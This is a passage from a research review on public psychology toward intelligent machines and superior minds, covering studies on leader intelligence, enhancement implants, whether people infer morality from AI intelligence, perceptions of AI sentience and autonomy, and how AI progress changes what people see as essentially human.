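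[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

This is greatest when z equals ½ plus the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.19, which corresponds to an IQ of 119. The table applies the formula to a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
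| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

The best IQ also depends on the group. It rises to about 129 in a group that averages 110, and it is higher in groups that mainly want tasks completed than in groups that mainly want emotional support.

This theory has no data behind its 16-point limit, and it assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. Simonton reasoned that simplifying would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Under that assumption, a machine far cleverer than everyone would have no superior critics, but it would also have no influence, because nobody would be within 16 points of it. If it could make itself understood by anyone, the limit would disappear and more intelligence would always bring more influence. Chatbots can already explain the same idea to a child and to a specialist in separate conversations, which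 a manager addressing a meeting cannot do.

### Testing the peak in managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They collected ratings of 379 managers from 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses. They had complete data, including scores on a 12-minute intelligence test, for 171 of the managers.

On eight of the ten measures of good leadership, ratings rose with IQ to a peak at about 120, then fell. The researchers had predicted a peak at 124, and the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. They had also expected managers with very low or very high IQs to score worst on ineffective styles, such as leaving staff without direction, but did not find this.

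The evidence that ratings fall at high IQs comes from few people. The managers' IQs averaged 111 and were roughly normally distributed, so only about ten of the 171 would have scored above 130. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which falls as steeply as it rises, so some of the decline reflects the shape they chose. However, the curve still appeared when they removed an unusually high or low score, and including intelligence improved predictions for managers whose data had not been used to fit the model.

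The study measured how good the managers looked to their colleagues, which may differ from how well they did the job. Antonakis and colleagues point out that historians' ratings of US presidents' performance correlate .55 with estimates of the presidents' intelligence, yet the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. The researchers quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also expect the best IQ to be much higher for chief executives, whose work involves more problem-solving and less emotional support, than for middle managers.

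### Partners who are almost too clever

Studies of romantic partners have found a similar pattern. In *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence*, Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi (2018) asked 383 people to rate the desirability of partners at different levels of intelligence, both sexually and for a long-term relationship. According to Vice, participants rated seven levels and scored the 90th percentile, an IQ of about 120, highest. They still found the 99th percentile, an IQ of about 135, attractive, but slightly less so.

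The agreement between this peak and the managers' is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers asked about only one level above the 90th percentile, and the true peak could be well above 120. Participants were also rating a number on a scale. In person, they might not notice the difference between IQs of 120 and 135, or might not mind it.

PsyPost reports that participants' own measured intelligence did not predict how strongly they said high intelligence attracted them. Difficulty in following a cleverer partner is therefore probably not the main explanation, since cleverer people would then be more attracted to high intelligence. In describing a follow-up study, the University of Western Australia, where Gignac works, suggests that very high intelligence makes some people feel insecure. The same study found that a partner could also be too easygoing, while kindness and good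 looks stopped adding to a partner's appeal at the 90th percentile but did not reduce it. People may therefore be wary of extremes in several traits, not only intelligence.

Of these findings, insecurity about a partner is the least likely to apply to machines, because people choosing a diagnostic system don't have to worry about losing it to someone cleverer.

### People with enhanced minds

An enhanced person is still a human rival, but their abilities come from technology. When the Pew Research Center (2016) asked Americans about a brain implant that would greatly improve how well they concentrate and process information, 66% said they would not want one and 32% said they would. Pew's *Majority says brain chip implants for improved cognitive abilities would be bad* (2022) found that most Americans thought such implants would be a bad idea for society. These polls can't separate dislike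 of very high intelligence from dislike of brain surgery.

*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments in which people read short stories about characters with brain implants. The stories kept the implant the same but varied how much it improved the character. People generally approved of an implant that relieved an ailment, and even of one that raised someone to the best human level. They were more opposed when it took someone beyond the human range.

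The pattern was the same for memory, general intelligence and emotional stability. Superhuman emotional stability does not obviously threaten anyone's job or self-image, so people seem to object to exceeding human limits in general as well as to being outsmarted. They may also worry about what a superhuman person would do, which an experiment about a man who takes an intelligence pill examines more directly.

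People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters were more opposed to implants, as were those who place a high moral value on loyalty, authority and purity. People who knew more science fiction were more approving. Science fiction may make implants seem less strange, or people who like the idea may read more science fiction.

Some objections are to changing a human being, so they don't necessarily apply to a separate machine, even a very intelligent one. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, Muslim undergraduates often objected that brain chips alter God's creation and show ingratitude for it.

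Other objections may fade as a technology spreads. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues note that a seventeenth-century Ottoman sultan banned drinking coffee in public, which hardly anyone today considers a moral problem. In their experiments, people read about interventions such as Biaxonadil, an invented drug that improves concentration and has no side effects. Some read that a patient took an intervention to treat a disorder, and others that a healthy person took it to get ahead. The researchers also varied the share of potential users who took it, from 10% to 90%. When that share was higher, participants saw less of a moral difference between treating a patient and enhancing a healthy person.

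This suggests that people will judge AI users less harshly as AI use spreads, but they won't necessarily like AI more. In the United States, AI use has grown while the share of people who are more excited than concerned about it has fallen. Martín and colleagues also tested a drug that makes a healthy person better, which is a much smaller change than an implant that makes someone superhuman.

### News of alien life

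Rivalry for jobs and partners can't explain how people react to life on another planet. Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, compared how people expect to feel about such a discovery with how they respond to a real announcement. The life was microbial, so the study is about reactions to novelty and is weak evidence of how people would respond to superior minds.

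The researchers asked 501 Americans to imagine that scientists had found microbes beyond Earth, and to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react. They gave 256 other Americans a 1996 *New York Times* article about possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars, and gave another 249 a 2010 article about a synthetic cell. A computer program then counted the emotional words in the responses.

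| What people described | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Their own predicted reaction to alien microbes | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Humanity's predicted reaction | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Their reaction to the Mars article | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Their reaction to the synthetic cell article | 5.1% | 2.0% |

As a group, people predicted their own reactions fairly well. Positive words outnumbered negative ones by 3.8 percentage points in these predictions and by 4.2 in the responses to the Mars article. People were much too pessimistic about everyone else, and the margin was less than one point when they predicted humanity's reaction. A similar error could affect polls about AI if pollsters ask how society will react instead of how respondents will.

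Reading an old article is a weak substitute for hearing real news. The researchers removed the dates, but Scientific American's *Is Humanity Ready for the Discovery of Alien Life?* notes that some participants probably realised the stories weren't new. The predictions and reactions also came from different people. A program that counts single words can count "not happy" as a positive reaction.

Kwon and colleagues asked people to rate their concern about risks and their excitement about rewards. The average was 4.0 for concern and 2.5 for excitement, on a scale that, according to the paper, ran from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). If that description is right, people were more excited than concerned, which agrees with the other results. Kwon and colleagues concluded instead that people saw more risk than reward, which seemed to contradict those results.

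The synthetic cell may be a better comparison for AI than the Martian fossils, because people made it. Responses to it contained about four times as many negative words and four times as many risk words as responses to the fossils. But the balance of positive and negative words differed only marginally between the articles, and the balance of reward and risk words did not differ significantly, so this is at most a hint that people are warier of life that humans create.

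There is much less evidence about intelligent aliens. ASU News' *The future of humans' relationship with space and alien life* (2018) describes an unpublished analysis in which Michael Varnum examined media coverage of the idea that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua might be a spaceship. The coverage was more positive than negative, but journalists were writing about a remote possibility, and people would not have to do anything about a spaceship that was only passing through the solar system. According to National Geographic (2018), Varnum told reporters that people would not be happy if a hostile fleet appeared near Jupiter.

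## What people infer about a machine from its intelligence

Social psychologists have found that, broadly, people want to know whether anyone they meet means harm and whether that person could do any. A machine's intelligence is evidence only of what it can do, but people tend to treat it as evidence of what the machine wants. They expect a more intelligent AI to be kinder and fairer, though they don't reliably expect it to be less dangerous.

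### Competence, warmth and the capacity to feel

People judge one another mainly on competence, which covers intelligence and skill, and on warmth or morality, which covers kindness, honesty and good intentions. These two dimensions also apply to software. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, matches competence to whether an AI system does what its users need, and warmth to whether it shows good intentions toward them.

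Competence and morality don't always go together, as with a skilled fraudster or a kind but incompetent plumber, but people's impression of one affects their impression of the other. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research by Stellar and Willer in which people judged those who had behaved immorally to be less competent, while also saying that moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

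People also judge what kind of mind something has on two other dimensions: agency, the capacity to reason, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, hunger or joy. A baby seems high in experience and low in agency. A fraudster is high in both, so having feelings does not make someone warm.

People credit chatbots with a fair amount of agency but very little experience. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states linked to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for the ten linked to experience, such as fear and pleasure. For consciousness itself, 43% chose the lowest possible score, and the median was 6. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson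 and Evans, 2026) describes survey research that puts AI systems in a fairly narrow band of perceived mind, within a range that includes rocks and humans.

### OmegaAI and Tom

Myers and Everett tested whether people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom and preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting the data. Eight studies featured an invented AI system called OmegaAI, and five of those also featured an invented man called Tom.

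In some studies, one group read that experts had tested OmegaAI and found its intelligence extremely high, and another group read that they had found it very low. In other studies, the same people rated OmegaAI twice, before and after a breakthrough in machine learning suddenly made it far more intelligent. Tom became more intelligent by taking a pill. Participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous OmegaAI or Tom would be, usually from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

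The table gives the results for AI as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A plus sign means the rating was higher when the AI was more intelligent.

| Study | What participants read | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts expect AI to surpass humans, or never to match them | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
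| Pilot B | OmegaAI succeeds or fails at designing a vaccine | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | Sudden upgrade from about the level of ChatGPT | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | Sudden upgrade into an autonomous agent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
| 1a | Intelligence very low or extremely high | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| 1b | Sudden upgrade from very low intelligence | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| 2a | Low or high ability to achieve its goals | +0.89 | +1.32 | −0.08 |
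| 2b | Sudden upgrade in that ability | +1.07 | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| 3 | The same upgrade, with participants estimating the change | +0.92 | +0.78 | +0.46 |

In the last three rows, the morality column shows moral motivation, the wish to do good. The figures from the studies of sudden upgrades are calculated by dividing by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

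People rated the more intelligent AI as more moral in all nine studies, but the ratings started low. In Study 1a, the average rating was 2.55 for the unintelligent OmegaAI and 3.49 for the highly intelligent one, both below the midpoint of 4. In all six studies that asked about morality as a whole, people rated even the highly intelligent AI as less moral than the average person.

People may also give an unintelligent machine a low score because they think it can't be moral, not because it seems immoral. Most people would give a toaster a 1 for this reason. Part of the rise could therefore come from people seeing a more intelligent OmegaAI as capable of being moral or immoral.

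### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

It would be reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to understand moral rules better, but much less reasonable to expect it to care about them more. A fraudster, for example, may understand exactly what other people consider wrong without caring about it. In their last three studies, Myers and Everett asked about understanding and caring separately. They also defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals OmegaAI or Tom had.

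Participants expected an AI that was better at achieving any goal to also be better at understanding, predicting and explaining right and wrong (moral competence). They also expected it to be keener to help others, avoid harm and be fair (moral motivation). Both effects were large, at 1.25 to 1.55 for competence and 0.89 to 1.07 for motivation. After the upgrade in Study 2b, participants rated the AI's moral motivation slightly above the average person's.

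One of the three questions about motivation was how fair OmegaAI was, which included being unbiased and impartial. Some people may see impartiality as something machines are good at, so that question may also have measured competence.

Another possible explanation is a halo effect, in which people who hear one good thing about someone rate everything else about them more highly. Myers and Everett doubt this explains their results, because the effects were uneven. In Pilot D, for example, making OmegaAI more moral raised its perceived intelligence much more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality.

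In Study 1b, the pill took Tom from very low to superhuman intelligence, but his morality rating rose only from 3.99 to 4.22, while OmegaAI's rose from 2.43 to 3.54. People seem to assume that an unintelligent man is already reasonably decent, which leaves him less room to improve. Tom's danger rating also rose, from 3.34 to 3.98, while OmegaAI's did not change. Study 2b found a similar rise in Tom's danger rating, which is consistent with the unease other people have expressed about superhuman brain implants.

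The results for Tom are less clear when nobody upgrades him. Myers and Everett write that in Study 1a high intelligence made him seem less dangerous, but the averages in their supplement show that it made him seem slightly more dangerous, by a difference small enough to be chance.

### Why trust and perceived danger can rise together

More intelligence raised trust in AI in eight of the nine studies. It raised perceived danger in four, lowered it slightly in two and made no measurable difference in three. In Pilot A, people who read that AI would surpass humans trusted future AI more than the other group did (3.80 against 3.26) and also thought it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05).

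These answers need not conflict. A householder may trust a master locksmith more than an amateur, while knowing that the locksmith could break into far more houses. Trust depends largely on what someone is likely to do, while danger also depends on what they could do. If people think that intelligence makes a machine both better intentioned and more capable of harm, they will trust it more, but may see it as either more or less dangerous.

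Study 3 partly supports this explanation. Participants who expected a bigger gain in moral motivation also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness and a smaller increase in danger. Expecting a bigger gain in moral competence was not linked to a smaller expected increase in danger. With motivation taken into account, it was linked to slightly less trust, perhaps because people find a machine that understands morality without caring about it unsettling.

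Average trust and average fear can also rise together because some participants become more trusting while others become more afraid. The published averages don't show how often both rose in the same person. Some trust questionnaires would hide the pattern. Myers and Everett point to a widely used one that counts expecting harm from a system as a lack of trust, so a rise in both would partly cancel out in the score.

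The studies' findings conflict most on danger, and differences in the stories explain only some of the conflict. In Pilot B, OmegaAI showed its intelligence by finding a promising vaccine, and perceived danger fell slightly. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this story mixed intelligence with doing good, and their later studies used more general descriptions.

Pilot C is the only study in which trust fell, from 3.82 to 3.64. It is also one of the closest to the present situation, because OmegaAI began at about the level of ChatGPT and then became superintelligent. Ratings of danger rose from 4.06 to 4.89, and ratings of morality rose by less than in any other study. In Studies 1b and 2b, OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and a trust rating of about 2.5, so much of the gain in trust may have come from its no longer being useless. The starting point can't explain everything, since OmegaAI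 also ended those studies with more trust than it had at the end of Pilot C. Still, the evidence that intelligence increases trust is stronger when a poor machine becomes a good one than when a good machine becomes superintelligent.

In Study 2b the upgrade greatly increased trust in OmegaAI but had no clear effect on trust in Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people find it less natural to imagine a machine being cruel. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that participants who explained their ratings of an AI's ethics often mentioned its lack of ulterior motives. They found AI more acceptable for checking whether others were complying with moral rules than for making moral decisions, which some thought too emotional and complex for a machine. If people already assume that a machine has no selfish motives, their main remaining doubt is whether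 it is competent. Higher intelligence removes that doubt, but it doesn't show that a person is honest.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

In AI safety research, the orthogonality thesis is the idea that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Nick Bostrom set it out in 2012, and Stuart Armstrong defended it in 2013. If they are right, a machine built to make paperclips would get better at making them as its intelligence grew, but no more concerned about anyone who got in its way. Armstrong compared expecting otherwise to expecting a chess computer to start working on famine relief once it played well enough.

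Some philosophers have tied goodness more closely to reason. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. If a clever enough mind could discover moral truths, and if recognising them is enough to make anyone act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. The second condition is harder to defend, since people often seem to know what is right and do something else.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it is compatible with intelligent machines usually behaving well. Studies that Myers and Everett cite found that more capable deployed AI systems tend to match human moral judgments more closely. Someone who assumes that a smarter chatbot will behave better may therefore be making a good guess about current products.

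Myers and Everett reply that developers produce this match through training. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give the kind they prefer. They also train models on written principles and try to provoke bad behaviour before release. A capable model that hasn't had this training, or that someone has retrained to remove it, does not match human judgments in the same way. People who expect the match because a model is intelligent are right for the wrong reason, and will be wrong if a company cuts its safety work to keep up with a competitor.

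This is a good answer, because participants read only that a breakthrough had made OmegaAI more intelligent, which gave them no grounds for assuming that its developers had also done more safety training. Myers and Everett also argue that training makes a model act as if it cares, whereas their participants believed OmegaAI actually cared. It is harder to establish what participants believed from a rating scale, since someone who calls a machine "motivated to help" may mean only that it will help.

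Some worry that people who think smarter machines are automatically safer will stop demanding the work that makes them safe. American polls show little sign of this so far, since most respondents want developers to hold back superhuman AI at least until someone has shown it to be safe.

### Independence and feelings

A machine's independence may affect people's reactions as much as its ability does. *Beyond the Machine*, a 2026 theoretical paper, proposes that people generally welcome competence in AI but may find a very competent system domineering and threatening if it acts on its own instead of serving as a tool.

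*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 US adults read about an invented assistant called Corion, whose job was always to do calculations, solve problems, and find and summarise information. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the last two varied both.

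Overall, sentience increased moral consideration (the belief that people should treat AI systems fairly and with respect) more than autonomy did, while autonomy had the larger effect on the belief that AI may harm people. Both made participants see more of a mind in Corion, with effects of 2.14 for sentience in the second experiment and 1.47 for autonomy in the first.

Sentience also made AI seem more harmful in the second experiment, by about as much as autonomy had in the first (0.32 and 0.28). But people who read that Corion had feelings also assumed that it made its own decisions. When Pauketat and colleagues specified both traits in the last two experiments, sentience no longer affected perceived harm, while autonomy still did. Sentient AI may therefore have seemed threatening mainly because people assumed it was autonomous. The third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT,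 so changes in the news could also have contributed to the different result.

The difference between the effects of sentience and autonomy is small. In the third experiment, sentience explained about 4% of the variation in how people thought others should treat AI, and autonomy about 1%. In the fourth, which had twice as many participants, each explained about 2%. Autonomy explained only 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm in that experiment. These questions were about AI in general, and a story about one imaginary assistant was unlikely to change people's views of the whole technology much. Neither trait consistently affected support for banning advanced AI.

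### Whether people expect machines to have feelings

Many people expect something like the sentient Corion to exist this century. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked how likely it was that an AI system would have subjective experience, which they defined as having a point of view from which one perceives and feels things.

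| When an AI has subjective experience | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks in the survey. Someone who shares the public's view and meets an AI that does one of these tasks well will have to conclude that it has subjective experience or change their mind about what the task requires.

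People who infer good intentions from intelligence don't seem to infer them from feelings. In the same survey, 59% of the public and 46% of researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Both groups were divided on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked Americans about sentient AI since 2021. In its first survey, of 1,232 people, 75% thought sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 48% would include them in the "moral circle" of beings whose interests count. The institute reports that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but so did perceived threat and support for bans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) calls the level of moral concern in those years "surprisingly high".

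In the most recent results, from late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of Americans thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. Support for a ban on developing it was 66%, up from 58% in 2021. People can support a ban and still want sentient machines to be treated well.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a government ban, with 31% of the public in favour and 41% against. Part of the difference arises because the Sentience Institute leaves people with no opinion out of its percentages, while Dreksler and colleagues include the 28% of the public who neither agreed nor disagreed or did not know. Leaving them out would raise support to only 43%, so the wording or the samples must also have mattered.

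### Reading about a machine and using one

OmegaAI and Corion exist only in vignettes, the short written descriptions used in almost all of these experiments. When participants in Study 1a read about OmegaAI, they were even asked to suppose that the experts' assessments were entirely correct. In ordinary life, people have to judge a machine's intelligence from how fluently it writes, whether its last answer was right and what its maker claims. They also see how it behaves, so someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a source has evidence about its honesty that participants reading about OmegaAI lacked.

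The participants may be unusual too. Myers and Everett recruited through the paid-research website Prolific, as did Pauketat and colleagues. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for it, and 64% of them had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups within an experiment, but the effects could be larger or smaller among people who know less about AI.

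Colombatto and colleagues did measure behaviour. Their participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to take its advice. This suggests that perceived intelligence affects what people do as well as what they say, but the task did not involve any moral behaviour by the machine. Myers and Everett propose letting people watch an AI play trust games or make moral decisions. This would test whether a machine seems as moral when people see its intelligence for themselves as when they only read about it.

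## How AI's advance changes what people value in being human

People who learn that machines can reason tend to say that love, humour and morality are more essential to being human. But in some experiments, reading about an emotionally skilled machine made people see slightly less humanity in strangers and care less about how a company treated its workers.

### Distinctiveness threat

According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. They want those groups to stand out from others, preferably for something good. Distinctiveness threat is the sense that another group or kind of being is erasing what sets one's own group apart.

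Suppose a town's residents are proud of having the only good bakery in their valley, and then a better one opens in the next town. They can try to bake better bread, move, or change what they are proud of by deciding that bread never mattered much or that the river makes their town special. Psychologists call this last response social creativity.

When a machine learns to do something that only people could do, such as play Go well, that ability no longer sets people apart. People can then give more weight to the abilities machines still lack, less to those machines have gained, or both. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* that this response, called social creativity, is the most practical one to AI, since machines are unlikely to lose the abilities they have gained.

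In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that an AI's defeat of a human Go champion threatened people's view of rationality as a human trait. In later studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to call emotional responsiveness uniquely human and to rate humans as better at it.

### The AI effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested the same idea at Stanford University in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had noticed that conversations about AI's victories at Go drifted to what AI couldn't yet do.

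The researchers began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, including using logic, using language, communicating, remembering things and detecting sounds. The other ten were "distinctive" to humans, including having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The gap between humans and AI was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. Respondents rated humans as more capable of all 20, even doing computations, so the "shared" attributes were only those on which they thought AI came close to humans.

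In the second study, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect. They had also expected the AI group to rate the attributes humans share with AI lower, but it did not.

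One of the remaining studies tested whether the effect came instead from thinking of something non-human in human terms, which an article about trees might not encourage. Another tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. The last found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect, even without an article.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Their list of which attributes are distinctively human and which are shared with AI is also dated. Many people have now had a chatbot make them laugh, and anyone who thinks it has a sense of humour would count that attribute as shared. If the effect still holds, that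 person should put more weight on the attributes that still seem distinctively human, such as love or relationships.

Monin expects employers to value interpersonal skills more as AI improves. But people who call a trait essential may behave differently when something depends on it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, participants presented themselves to an assessor by ranking attributes. Those facing an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than those facing a human. The researchers asked a further group to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and this group presented itself as the least analytical of all. The differences were small, but they suggest that people adapt to what they think the assessor wants. A job applicant could sincerely believe that love is the essence of being human and still emphasize her analytical skills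 to screening software.

### Whether people also give up on reason

Unlike Santoro and Monin, Xu and colleagues found that people downgrade the abilities that machines acquire. They ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first two, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, while others read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. In the third, everyone read about progress in robotics. Some then read that robots' agency was similar to humans', and others that it rested on fundamentally different mechanisms.

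Participants rated abilities from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). In the table, the first number in each pair is from the group that read the more impressive account of robots.

| Experiment | Agency, such as planning and communication | Experience, such as desires and emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 and 5.20 | – |
| 2 | 4.85 and 5.27 | 6.12 and 6.19 |
| 3 | 4.63 and 4.84 | 6.21 and 6.16 |

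The differences in agency were moderate in the first two experiments and small in the third. None of the differences in experience was larger than chance could explain.

Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no drop because they asked about abilities long associated with machines, such as computation, which people never considered very important to being human. That can't be the whole explanation, because communication is on both lists.

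A simpler possible explanation is that the studies used different scales. Santoro and Monin asked only how essential an ability was to humans, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it was more essential to humans or to robots. On the second scale, someone who has just learned that robots plan well may rate planning closer to the robot end without thinking it any less essential to humans. So there is better evidence that people value an ability more once it is distinctively human than that they value it less once machines have it.

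In the second experiment, participants who read about capable robots reported more distinctiveness threat (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7), but this accounted for only about a fifth of the change in how they rated agency.

### Views of one's own mind

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own capacity to act and to feel before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, people rated themselves higher on both capacities but were less inclined to call either one uniquely human. The developmental psychologist pilyoung, writing under the same title, puts the sample at 133 people. That is small, and answering the same questions twice may have changed some ratings.

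The evidence that AI can raise people's confidence is stronger. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) report experiments with 6,801 people who saw jokes, stories, poems or pictures. Participants who believed AI had made the work were more confident in their own creativity than those who believed another person had made the same work. They could also become more willing to try the activity themselves, though not necessarily better at it.

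Reich and Teeny attribute this to people comparing themselves with something they consider less able. Most people assume that AI is bad at creative work, so reading its jokes makes them feel funnier. The boost appeared whether the work was good or bad, so it seems to depend on AI's reputation rather than the quality of the work. It was weaker for factual tasks, where people consider AI their equal or better. If AI's reputation for creativity improves, the boost should shrink.

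### When a machine seems to have feelings

Thinking about one example can shift people's judgment of a whole category, or of themselves, towards the example (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). People who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less, which is assimilation. People also rate themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda (assimilation), but less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan (contrast). A moderate example seems to belong with the thing people are judging, while an extreme one becomes a standard to measure it against.

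Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that if a robot seems to have feelings, people may start to place it in the same category as humans. But they still think it has much less of a mind than a person, so including it lowers their estimate of humans in general and makes people seem less human.

In their first study, 195 participants watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Average support was 3.04 out of 7 after the dancing and 2.64 after the parkour, so both groups still disliked these ideas on average.

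The second study tested for contrast. All 451 participants read a description of the robot, and some read that it had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. They then rated people in general on traits such as being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". In the table, higher numbers mean participants saw less humanity in people.

| Robot in the video | Ordinary abilities | Superhuman vision |
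|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Doing parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human than the parkour robot did when it had ordinary abilities, but more human when it had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill argue that participants contrasted people with the robot because X-ray vision put it so clearly outside the human range. The result is also evidence against the idea that people think less of humanity because machines outperform it, since the more powerful robot should then have made people seem even less human.

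A superintelligence that seemed alien might therefore do less harm to people's view of one another than a sympathetic chatbot. This is an extrapolation, because the robot's superhuman ability was eyesight, not intelligence. A machine with superhuman intelligence could be better at conversation and so seem more humanlike.

Kim and McGill's third study separated the effect of an AI's apparent emotion from that of its intelligence. They told each of 651 participants about one of three invented medical services: a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a sophisticated diagnostic program, or a basic program that summarises surveys. Participants who were told about the therapist saw less humanity in people than those told about the survey program (3.12 compared with 2.86, where a higher score means less perceived humanity). The diagnostic program, at 2.92, made no measurable difference,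 so high intelligence without apparent emotion did not seem to be enough to produce the effect.

The fourth study included a real choice. Its 280 participants read either that AI could understand and even "feel" human emotions or that it had no real emotional understanding. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human).

| What participants read | AI | Average person | Chose the Amazon gift card |
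|---|---|---|---|
| AI lacks emotional understanding | 27 | 83 | 52% |
| AI has emotional understanding | 41 | 78 | 65% |

After reading an article about dehumanizing conditions in Amazon's warehouses, participants could enter a draw for a $25 gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Those who had also read about emotional AI were more likely to pick Amazon. This is a revealed preference, although a modest one, since only the winner received a card. An article praising AI may also have improved participants' opinion of a technology company such as Amazon, regardless of what they thought of its workers.

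These results are compatible with the AI effect because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much humanity people have. Someone can believe that emotions are the most important part of being human and still see a little less emotional depth in strangers. Many people now talk to chatbots that respond sympathetically, so both effects could occur in the same person.

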